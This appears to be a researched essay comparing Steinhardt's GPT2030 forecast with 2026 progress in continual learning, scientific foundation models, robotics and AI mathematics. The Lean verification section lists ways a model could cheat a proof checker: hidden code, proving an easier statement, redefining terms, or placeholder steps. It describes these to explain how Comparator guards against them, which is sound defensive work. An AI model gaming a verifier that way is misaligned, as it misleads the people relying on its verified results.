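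*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with frozen weights can learn from just the feedback they get in their ordinary work. However, shared notes can mislead agents. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes down a rule for fixing errors at the edges of a range. If every task draws on the same memory, the agent may retrieve the rule while fixing a sorting problem, where it does not apply. The paper therefore measures how each new skill affects performance on other kinds of task as well as on its own kind.

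### How well the substitutes work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It has six sequences of related problems, each with a hidden pattern that a system can learn only from experience. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have meaningless names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent can look things up to 15 times per question and scores higher for using fewer lookups. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

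The benchmark runs each system twice, once with its experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The gain is the difference between the two scores divided by the largest improvement possible. A system that scores 40 out of 100 when starting fresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Share of possible gain | Cost of a run |
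|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |
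| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats systems designed to manage memory. It did beat the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 did as well as full history with the same model, and the margins of error are several points wide. More importantly, even the best system got only a quarter of the possible benefit. Systems kept early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong. On one sequence, about finding the causes of disease across several studies, no system learned much, although experts had judged the pattern learnable. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

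That benchmark did not test any system that changes its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly in November, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model worked through 109 tasks in four settings. It made 16 attempts at a time on each task, and the experimenters scored the first 16 before letting it learn from them. To update the weights, they used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek. The experiment was a small version of Hinton's scheme, with 16 copies instead of a million.

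| Success rate | Fixing one code library | File tasks in simulated apps | Simulated lab measurements | Repairing database queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weight updates | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past successes in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

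Keeping past successes in context helped much more than updating the weights, and doing both was only slightly better on average. Weight updates matched context only on the database queries, where the model had 44 tasks to learn from, about twice as many as elsewhere. This may mean weight updates need more experience to be effective, but one case is weak evidence. Another way of updating the weights, which trains the model to imitate what it would have written with hindsight, left it slightly worse than no learning.

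The model also behaved differently under the two methods. With past attempts in context, it stopped looking up information it already had, but it also skipped checks that each new task needed. On the last database task of one run, it submitted all 16 answers without trying any queries first. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added weight updates, the model went back to checking its work and still avoided the needless lookups.

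Other researchers want to change the model's design. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that updates its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information does not wipe out old. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. The benchmarks also did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

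### Is this the main obstacle?

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that language models are held back by their inability to learn from experience. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use them to help produce the podcast, and rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved. The models did not, however long Patel spent rewriting their instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

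Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and expected enormous effects when it did. Copies doing different jobs could combine what they learned, and the result might soon amount to a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. Patel therefore accepts Hinton's argument about sharing, but thinks a single copy can't yet learn well from its own work.

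An AI 2027 co-author commented below the essay that this ability would probably arrive by the end of 2028, because AI systems that program better than people will speed up the research it requires. In the AI 2027 scenario, models gradually move to weekly and then daily training on data that includes more and more real work. Cursor was already retraining more than once a day in 2026, although only for coding.

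Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed in another reply Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is nothing like human learning. Greenblatt argued that people at work learn in much the same way, mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but these are differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses limited models before learning efficiency did in most useful work, and that AI could automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people. If models did match people's efficiency, the effect would be immediate. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs of computation, so a training run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would contain more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning.

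Events since then support Greenblatt on research and Patel on ordinary jobs. Agents with frozen weights have settled open mathematical questions, where the problem statement contains nearly everything they need and a program can check the answer. An editor's job depends on one employer's unwritten taste, and in that kind of work the best measured systems still fail to use most of their experience. As models improve in other ways, the inability to learn on the job should limit them in a larger share of the work they can't yet do.

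Predictions of a quick solution have not come true so far. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In September, Patel (2026) asked three researchers which technical problem would be most to blame if superintelligence did not exist by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thought this unlikely, but said that a failure to solve continual learning would be part of the most probable explanation.

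In a December 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel later forecast that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Counted from the essay's publication, that would be the end of 2030 at the earliest, about when Steinhardt expected a million copies to be learning together.

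## New kinds of data, tools and robots

The last of Steinhardt's five properties concerns GPT2030's training data. He expected developers to use not only text and images but also data that people have little intuition for, such as molecular structures and brain scans. A model trained directly on such data might develop an intuition for it, as people have for faces, and form concepts that people lack. He thought GPT2030 might understand stars and genes much better than people do while struggling with basic physical tasks.

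His first reason was economic. A protein designer would like to ask in plain words what part of a protein does, or request a change to it, which requires a model that handles both proteins and language. He expected the same for any data that matters to a major industry, such as medical data or engineers' design files. His second reason was that good text was in short supply, while other kinds of data were plentiful. Genomics was producing around 0.1 exabytes a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and he expected astronomy to reach exabytes a day soon.

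### Genomes, galaxies and brain scans

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. The nonprofit Arc Institute and Nvidia trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from over 128,000 genomes (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, 2025). It learns to predict the next letter, as a text model predicts the next token, and it can take in a million letters at once.

A model trained this way assigns a probability to any stretch of DNA, which researchers can use to judge mutations. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that makes the sequence much less probable is more likely to do damage. On variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling benign mutations from potentially harmful ones. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model can predict the effects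 of mutations without extra training for the task. Evo 2 can also write new DNA, up to the length of a simple bacterium's genome.

Evo 2 has a large gap, though, in what it has learned about how DNA folds. In human cells, DNA folds into loops, which affects which genes are active. In *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model*, Lee (2026) altered sites that matter for the folding and found that the smaller version of Evo 2 did not distinguish these changes from random alterations of the same kind. The model had learned the local patterns around the sites where a folding protein attaches, but not the larger structure they produce. Lee thinks the remedy is to train on measurements of the folding itself and on different cell types, and that reading longer stretches of DNA will not be enough.

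In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained an astronomy model on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars. The observations include 39 kinds of data, from telescope images and spectra (the brightness of an object's light at each wavelength) to single measurements. Software converts the data into tokens, and the model learns how different measurements relate by predicting an object's hidden tokens from others. Astronomers can give the model whichever kinds of data they have for an object. The smallest version's estimates of redshift, the stretching of light that indicates a galaxy's distance, account for 75% of the variation between galaxies when based on overall brightness in a few colours, 93% with an image added, and nearly all of it with a spectrum as well.

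Parker and colleagues also tested AION-1 on sorting galaxies by shape into ten classes. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, using about 6,400 labelled galaxies.

| Model | Earlier training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | General-purpose images | 71.4% |
| EfficientNet | None | 80.0% |
| AION-1, 300 million weights | Astronomical observations | 84.0% |
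| AION-1, 800 million weights | Astronomical observations | 87.2% |
| AION-1, 3 billion weights | Astronomical observations | 86.5% |
| ZooBot | About 300,000 galaxy images labelled for shape | 89.6% |

DINOv2, a widely used vision model, did worse than EfficientNet, which was trained only on the labelled galaxies. The comparison is a little unfair, because DINOv2 received fewer colours and its weights were fixed, while all of EfficientNet's could be adjusted. Still, the result supports Steinhardt's assumption that a model needs training on an unfamiliar kind of data to be good at it. ZooBot, a specialist model, still did slightly better than AION-1, which was trained with far fewer labels.

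Many new models have appeared, but results like these are still fairly rare. Zhao and Ting (2026) argue in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that a large model trained on a lot of data should be called a "foundation model" only if what it has learned carries over to new tasks, instruments or kinds of object. They find that many astronomy models copy the design of language models but few have clearly shown this kind of transfer, and that the same is true in most of the physical sciences.

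AI researchers have mostly used brain scans as something for models to predict. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), at Meta, trained TRIBE v2 on over 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings, which track brain activity through blood flow, from 720 people. It takes in video, audio and language and predicts how a brain will respond, including for people and tasks not in its training data. Their paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), reports accuracy several times that of older linear models. Each input first goes through an existing Meta model, which for text is the language model Llama 3.2 (The Decoder, *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*). TRIBE v2 therefore uses a language model as a component, whereas Steinhardt imagined a general model being trained partly on brain scans. That may still happen. *Human brain data*, a 2026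 review, describes a growing number of studies in which training on brain recordings improved AI models at perceptual and language tasks.

### Concepts that people lack

None of these results shows a model forming a concept that is new to science. The internal features of Evo 2 that researchers could name matched known biology, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene and the DNA that viruses leave in bacteria.

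This is only weak evidence against Steinhardt's suggestion. Researchers identify a feature by finding something familiar that it responds to, so a feature for an unknown concept would look to them like an unexplained pattern. Finding such a feature would take a different kind of test, such as a prediction that surprises biologists and then holds up in the laboratory.

There is better evidence that models learn things they weren't explicitly taught. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model that learned to predict how cells in the visual cortex of mice respond to natural videos. It also predicted the cells' anatomical types and the connections between them. Neuroscientists already had those concepts, but the model learned about them from the cells' activity.

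A result from Google comes closer to a surprising prediction. Google and Yale adapted Gemma, Google's family of open language models, to data from single cells. According to Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology*, software lists a cell's most active genes in order of activity and gives the list to the model as a "cell sentence". In *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, Perozzi reports that the 27-billion-weight version produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, and that experiments on living cells confirmed it. One confirmed hypothesis does not establish a new concept, but it is the kind of result to expect if Steinhardt's argument is right.

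### Separate models and shared tools

The Gemma project also fits his picture of a single model that handles both language and unfamiliar data, but it produced a specialised model, separate from the ones Google offers for general use. GPT-6 Astra is further from the picture. OpenAI lists text and images as its inputs and text as its only output, and an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation says explicitly that it does not support audio or video. (Google's Gemini models have accepted both since the first generation, but these are hardly unfamiliar data.)

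A model's list of accepted inputs does not show every kind of data it has learned from. DNA sequences, machine code and records of network traffic can all be written as text, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably read some of each. But writing data as text can lose a lot of information. For example, a cell sentence lists a cell's most active genes in order of activity but leaves out how active each one is.

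In April 2026 OpenAI built a separate model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, a language model trained on common biology workflows, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that it scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of analysing biological data, against 73.2% for the general model GPT-5.4. The original GPT-5 had scored 61.1%, so general progress added about 12 points and specialising added about two more. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* also announced a free plugin that connects OpenAI's models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, which may matter more to working biologists than the two-point gain.

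Tool use is the part of the forecast that has advanced furthest. In 2023 ChatGPT had just gained plugins, and Steinhardt expected strong incentives to develop tool use further. GPT-6 Astra can search the web, run code, type commands into a hosted computer, edit files and operate ordinary software. It does all of this by writing text. To run a calculation, the model writes a program, other software executes it, and the result is added to the model's context. To operate a computer, the model receives a screenshot and writes an instruction to click at a certain point or type certain words. It then receives a new screenshot and writes the next instruction.

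A language model that handles only text and images can therefore use almost any program, including a scientific model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, cannot produce images itself, but image generation is one of its tools.

Tools largely meet the economic need that Steinhardt cited for training on new data. A chemist can get an explanation of a protein whether the general model was trained on protein data or calls a specialised model. But when a general model queries Evo 2 about a mutation, it receives only a probability, not the patterns in millions of other sequences that Evo 2 used to calculate it. Tool use therefore does not give a general model the intuition or new concepts that Steinhardt described.

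The shortage of text has not forced developers to turn to new kinds of data either, because reinforcement learning let them keep improving models on problems they could generate and check. The scientific data also looks smaller once it is in a form a model can use. Evo 2's 9.3 trillion letters of DNA are about 6% of the 160 trillion tokens of training data that the forecast implies for GPT2030.

Keeping the models separate also has advantages. Specialised models can take little compute to train. The largest AION-1 took 288 H100 chips three and a half days, and the chips that served OpenAI's users in late 2025 could do the same amount of computation in about three minutes. Mixing data can also hurt a model's performance. When Parker and colleagues added stars from the Gaia space telescope to the training data, AION-1 got worse at predicting images of galaxies. A separate model also makes it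 easier to control dangerous knowledge. Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without data on viruses and other pathogens that infect people, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to approved customers.

Steinhardt projected what GPT2030 would be trained on, so tools do not count under the forecast's exact wording. A developer could still train a general model on genomes or telescope data by 2030, and the scientific models show that the technical problems are manageable. But there is less commercial reason to do it than there seemed to be in 2023.

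### Robots and the model Ferrari

Steinhardt expected models to master physical machines more slowly than digital tools, because data from the physical world costs much more to collect and because evolution has made people very good at physical tasks, which makes them harder for robots to outperform. He was unsure whether to expect such mastery by 2030 and gave a 40% probability that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own by then.

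The car appears in a question on Metaculus. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would first meet four conditions. Manifold, a prediction market that copied the question, gives them in full:

1. It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who have been told to ask difficult questions try to tell it from a person through text, images and audio.
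2. Given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
3. It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The system must also be unified enough to report on its progress while it builds the car, which rules out a collection of separate programs for the four conditions.

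In October 2025 the forecasters' estimate was October 2033. By late 2026 Metaculus had it at 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 people taking part. Since a system has to meet all four conditions, a median date of April 2030 seems to imply at least even odds of a robot-built Ferrari by then, which is more optimistic than Steinhardt's 40%. This doesn't strictly follow, because a credible statement from a developer or a committee's vote can also settle the question without anyone building the car. The forecasters also disagree widely. Earlier in 2026, when the estimate was November 2030, Metaculus gave a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Manifold's much smaller market had an expected date in 2036, although a few very late guesses can easily make an average like this later.

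The robotics requirement is probably one of the main reasons the forecast date isn't earlier. The forecast for a companion question about "weakly general" AI, which has no robotics condition, was September 2027 when the forecast for the full question was November 2030. Part of that gap must come from the full question's harder Turing test, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much longer the robot will take.

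The forecast for a similar task, building a personal computer, is close to the one for the model Ferrari. In June 2026 the estimate on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, though from only 19 forecasters. One of the main obstacles listed there is handling several parts at once with millimetre precision, which assembling a model car also requires.

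Physical data might quickly get cheaper once robots are useful enough to sell. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* describes capable humanoid robots generating training data as they work, which helps improve the next ones. But Epoch AI expects this to matter only after many capable robots are in use, so it would do little to help build the first robot that can assemble a Ferrari.

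## Mathematics

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to outcompete most mathematicians and thought it could automate almost all mathematics research. Mathematics avoids both obstacles that he expected to slow down robots, because it needs no data from the physical world and evolution gave people no special talent for it. Mathematicians can also check a finished proof, so the field meets all of his conditions for being transformed. He noted that the United States has only about 3,000 mathematicians and that GPT2030 could do at least ten times their annual work every few days.

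### Forecasts and exams

One benchmark in 2023 was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Google's Minerva had solved 50% of them, better than most human competitors, and scores had risen by more than 30 points in a year. Steinhardt still saw easy improvements, such as reducing arithmetic errors and training on proofs that a computer can check. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a score of 92% by 2025. Their median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, was 2028.

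Both forecasts were too cautious. OpenAI reported a score of 94.8% on MATH for o1 in September 2024. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard with 35 of 42 points, The Sociable reports. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, and every model that year failed the sixth, typically the hardest, according to Planned Obsolescence. At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, several AI systems scored a perfect 42.

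Steinhardt also proposed his own test, in which the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) try to prove five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, given only the statements. He gave GPT2030 a 50% chance of proving more of them than the median faculty member and taking less than the median time on those it proves. Unlike Olympiad problems, these theorems come from working mathematics and were not designed to be solvable in an afternoon.

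### Famous open problems

AI systems began settling well-known open problems in May 2026. An open problem may have no short solution, and the obvious approaches have usually failed already.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Who or what solved it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | An internal OpenAI model | Disproved |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture, in three dimensions | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 | Disproved |
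| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, with a smooth outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | Solved |
| 18 October | Local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI models | Proved |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Proved |
| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes | OpenAI models | Disproved |

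The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number grew barely faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements with many more pairs, using tools from algebraic number theory. In comments that OpenAI published, the combinatorialist Noga Alon called the answer surprising and said he thought everyone in the field had worked on the problem at some point.

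The Hirsch result is as much theoretical computer science as geometry, because a standard method for solving optimisation problems moves along the edges of such shapes. OpenAI released it with a solution to another old question in optimisation, an algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. One version allows a smooth outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians had sometimes tried to make fluids behave strangely by using forces that weren't smooth, which this version rules out. OpenAI's agents proved in 88 hours that blowup can happen with a smooth force. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers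 challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the computing.

The run gives a rough idea of how much work GPT2030 could do. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work in total. If each wrote 54 tokens a second, as GPT-6 Astra does, their output would equal about 650 years of thought at human speed. The forecast's 1.8 million copies, at five times human speed, would produce that much in under an hour.

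Credit for this result is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI says it never saw that work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

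### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, whose values depend on the prime numbers. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they are all on the strip's centre line. The closer they are to that line, the more accurately a simple formula predicts the number of primes below any given number.

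Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude in August to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

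In October OpenAI published a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a narrowing sliver of the strip. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. OpenAI's theorem limits the formula's error in that count to roughly 10³⁵, and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10²⁰. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the hypothesis itself. The full proof followed six weeks later.

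Most people had expected a proof to take much longer. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year.

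Alpöge had a large part in the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he began in an easier setting and then steered the work towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what GPT2030 would do alone.

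### One proof from start to finish

A smaller result shows more clearly what a model can do without help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra a set of open problems, including one that Erdős posed in 1931 and later called perhaps his first serious problem.

Erdős asked how small N can be if n different positive whole numbers, none larger than N, are chosen so that no two selections from them have the same sum. Powers of two always work. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 15 different sums with N = 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with N = 7. Powers of two make N half of 2ⁿ, and the best construction before 2026 reduced it to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

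The model worked without guidance on a computer with no internet connection. It could write and run programs, use computer algebra, hand parts of the job to copies of itself, keep notes, search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and check how much time and money remained. After 27 hours and $405 of computing, it had disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. To do this, it constructed larger and larger square matrices of fractions, with determinants that shrink towards zero, and turned them into sets with the required property.

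The model had to submit its proof in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking and accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. A separate program, Comparator, protects the check against cheating:

1. It compiles the submission in a sealed environment, so that hidden code cannot change the verdict.
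2. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, including every definition the conjecture uses. This catches a submission that proves an easier statement or redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial.
3. It rejects the proof if it assumes anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the placeholder that Lean users write for steps they have not proved yet.
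4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning.

People contributed the question, the software and the mathematical literature. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose this one for the test. After the model finished, he found a more natural way to understand its argument, using lattices, which are regular grids of points. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their summaries of the solutions as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

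Steinhardt's argument about checking relied on this kind of verification, which works even for proofs that nobody could read. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it.

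A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean cannot check this itself (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The check is easy when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. OpenAI's theorem about the zeros of the zeta function takes nine lines to state and uses the library's existing definition of the function. The check is harder when the original problem is worded informally. One Erdős problem concerns the "density" of a set, which has several meanings. An earlier AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

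### How often models succeed

Famous proofs are weak evidence of how often models succeed because, as Tao put it, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A few tests now have published results for every problem attempted.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open Erdős conjectures. Bloom had previously criticised using his website as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. For this test he chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures of less certain importance from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

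OpenAI made the largest set of attempts. In October it published 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an internal model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the papers came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues report that the papers completely solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%.

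First Proof (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, uses problems that mathematicians have already solved. Its October round had ten problems in fields from topology to statistics, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

| Problems | System | Share solved | Limit or typical effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 open Erdős conjectures, chosen for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | 3% | $300 each |
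| The same 68 | Each of four other models | 0% | $300 each |
| 492 open conjectures on integer sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $50 each |
| 100 of those 492 | Claude Fable 5 | 44% | $200 each |
| About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI's internal model | 6% completely, 9% with partial results | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |
| 10 research problems with known short proofs | GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 24 hours for all ten |
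| The same 10 | ProofCouncil, which makes many calls to GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 24 hours for all ten |

Success rates clearly depend more on the choice of problems than on the choice of model. Current systems can prove most research results that have a dozen-page proof, a large minority of minor open conjectures, and very few of the problems that many experts have tried and failed to solve.

The 3% probably underestimates mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money translating it into Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks. The budget was also tiny compared with that of the Navier–Stokes run. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the 68, including Erdős's problem about sums. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

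Those extra attempts also show how much repetition helps. The model solved two of the conjectures on every attempt (six of six and four of four) and the other three on only some. It made 172 attempts in total on another 56 and never succeeded. Running many copies of the model would therefore raise the success rate on the few problems it can solve only some of the time, but would do little for most of the list unless the copies could build on each other's work.

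Solving these problems is cheap by the standards of research. At a 3% success rate and $300 an attempt, a solution to one of Bloom's conjectures costs about $10,000. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result in the October release at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly as 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. That many tokens equals four to 83 eight-hour days of human thought in the forecast's units.

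Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Errors could spread, though, because some of the papers build on others. One paper, on whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release.

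### The combinatorics test

No one appears to have run Steinhardt's own test, but several other tests share parts of it. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can prove theorems from leading conferences in theoretical computer science. The task is similar to Steinhardt's, but the model also receives earlier lemmas from the paper, which can reveal most of the route to a proof. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) is closer to his test because it uses each paper's main theorems and adds the definitions needed to understand them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples at random, as Steinhardt wanted, but from conjectures instead of proved theorems. None of these tests has a mathematics faculty work on the same problems.

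First Proof's results are the best guide to how the test would turn out. GPT-6 Astra proved seven of ten theorems from different fields. Few mathematicians could do that in a day, because a topologist would need weeks just to learn the background to a problem in statistics. Similarly, most UCSD faculty do not work in combinatorics, so the median member might prove one of the five theorems or none.

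The time condition also looks easy to meet. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total. At the model's standard price, that buys at most 720,000 output tokens, or an average of 72,000 per problem, which take about 22 minutes to generate.

GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably pass in 2026. The main doubt is that a random sample from a journal would include theorems with long proofs, which First Proof excluded. The test would also have to use papers newer than the model's training data, or the model might reproduce proofs from that data.

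Progress on this kind of problem has been fast. In First Proof's first round, early in 2026, models such as GPT-5.2 Pro gave confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. In the second round at least one system solved seven of the ten, and in the third every problem was solved by at least one system. The problems and systems changed each time, so this is only a rough trend. Open-weight models are well behind. Only one system in the third round used such a model, and all of its answers contained major errors.

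### Choosing questions and explaining answers

Steinhardt's test covers only proving theorems that someone else has stated. His broader claim, that GPT2030 could automate almost all mathematics research, also requires the model to decide what is worth proving and to explain the results. These tasks fit his conditions less well, because no program can check whether a question is interesting or an explanation is clear.

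Some mathematicians find choosing a question harder than answering it. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them. At present, people mostly choose the questions. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Claude produced the ideas, proofs and checking code, while the human author chose the problems, decided when to give up on them, and caught a substantial number of errors. Claude's August result on the zeta function is a partial exception because it came out of an attempt at something else, though it advanced a question that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

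The models are also clearly weak at explaining their work. First Proof's reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. ProofCouncil raised this to seven, but a third of its answers still received negative average marks for exposition. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

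Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they wanted more from a proof than confirmation. Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams thinks it is not yet possible to tell whether Alpöge's proof contains either. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which may teach them more even though it came second.

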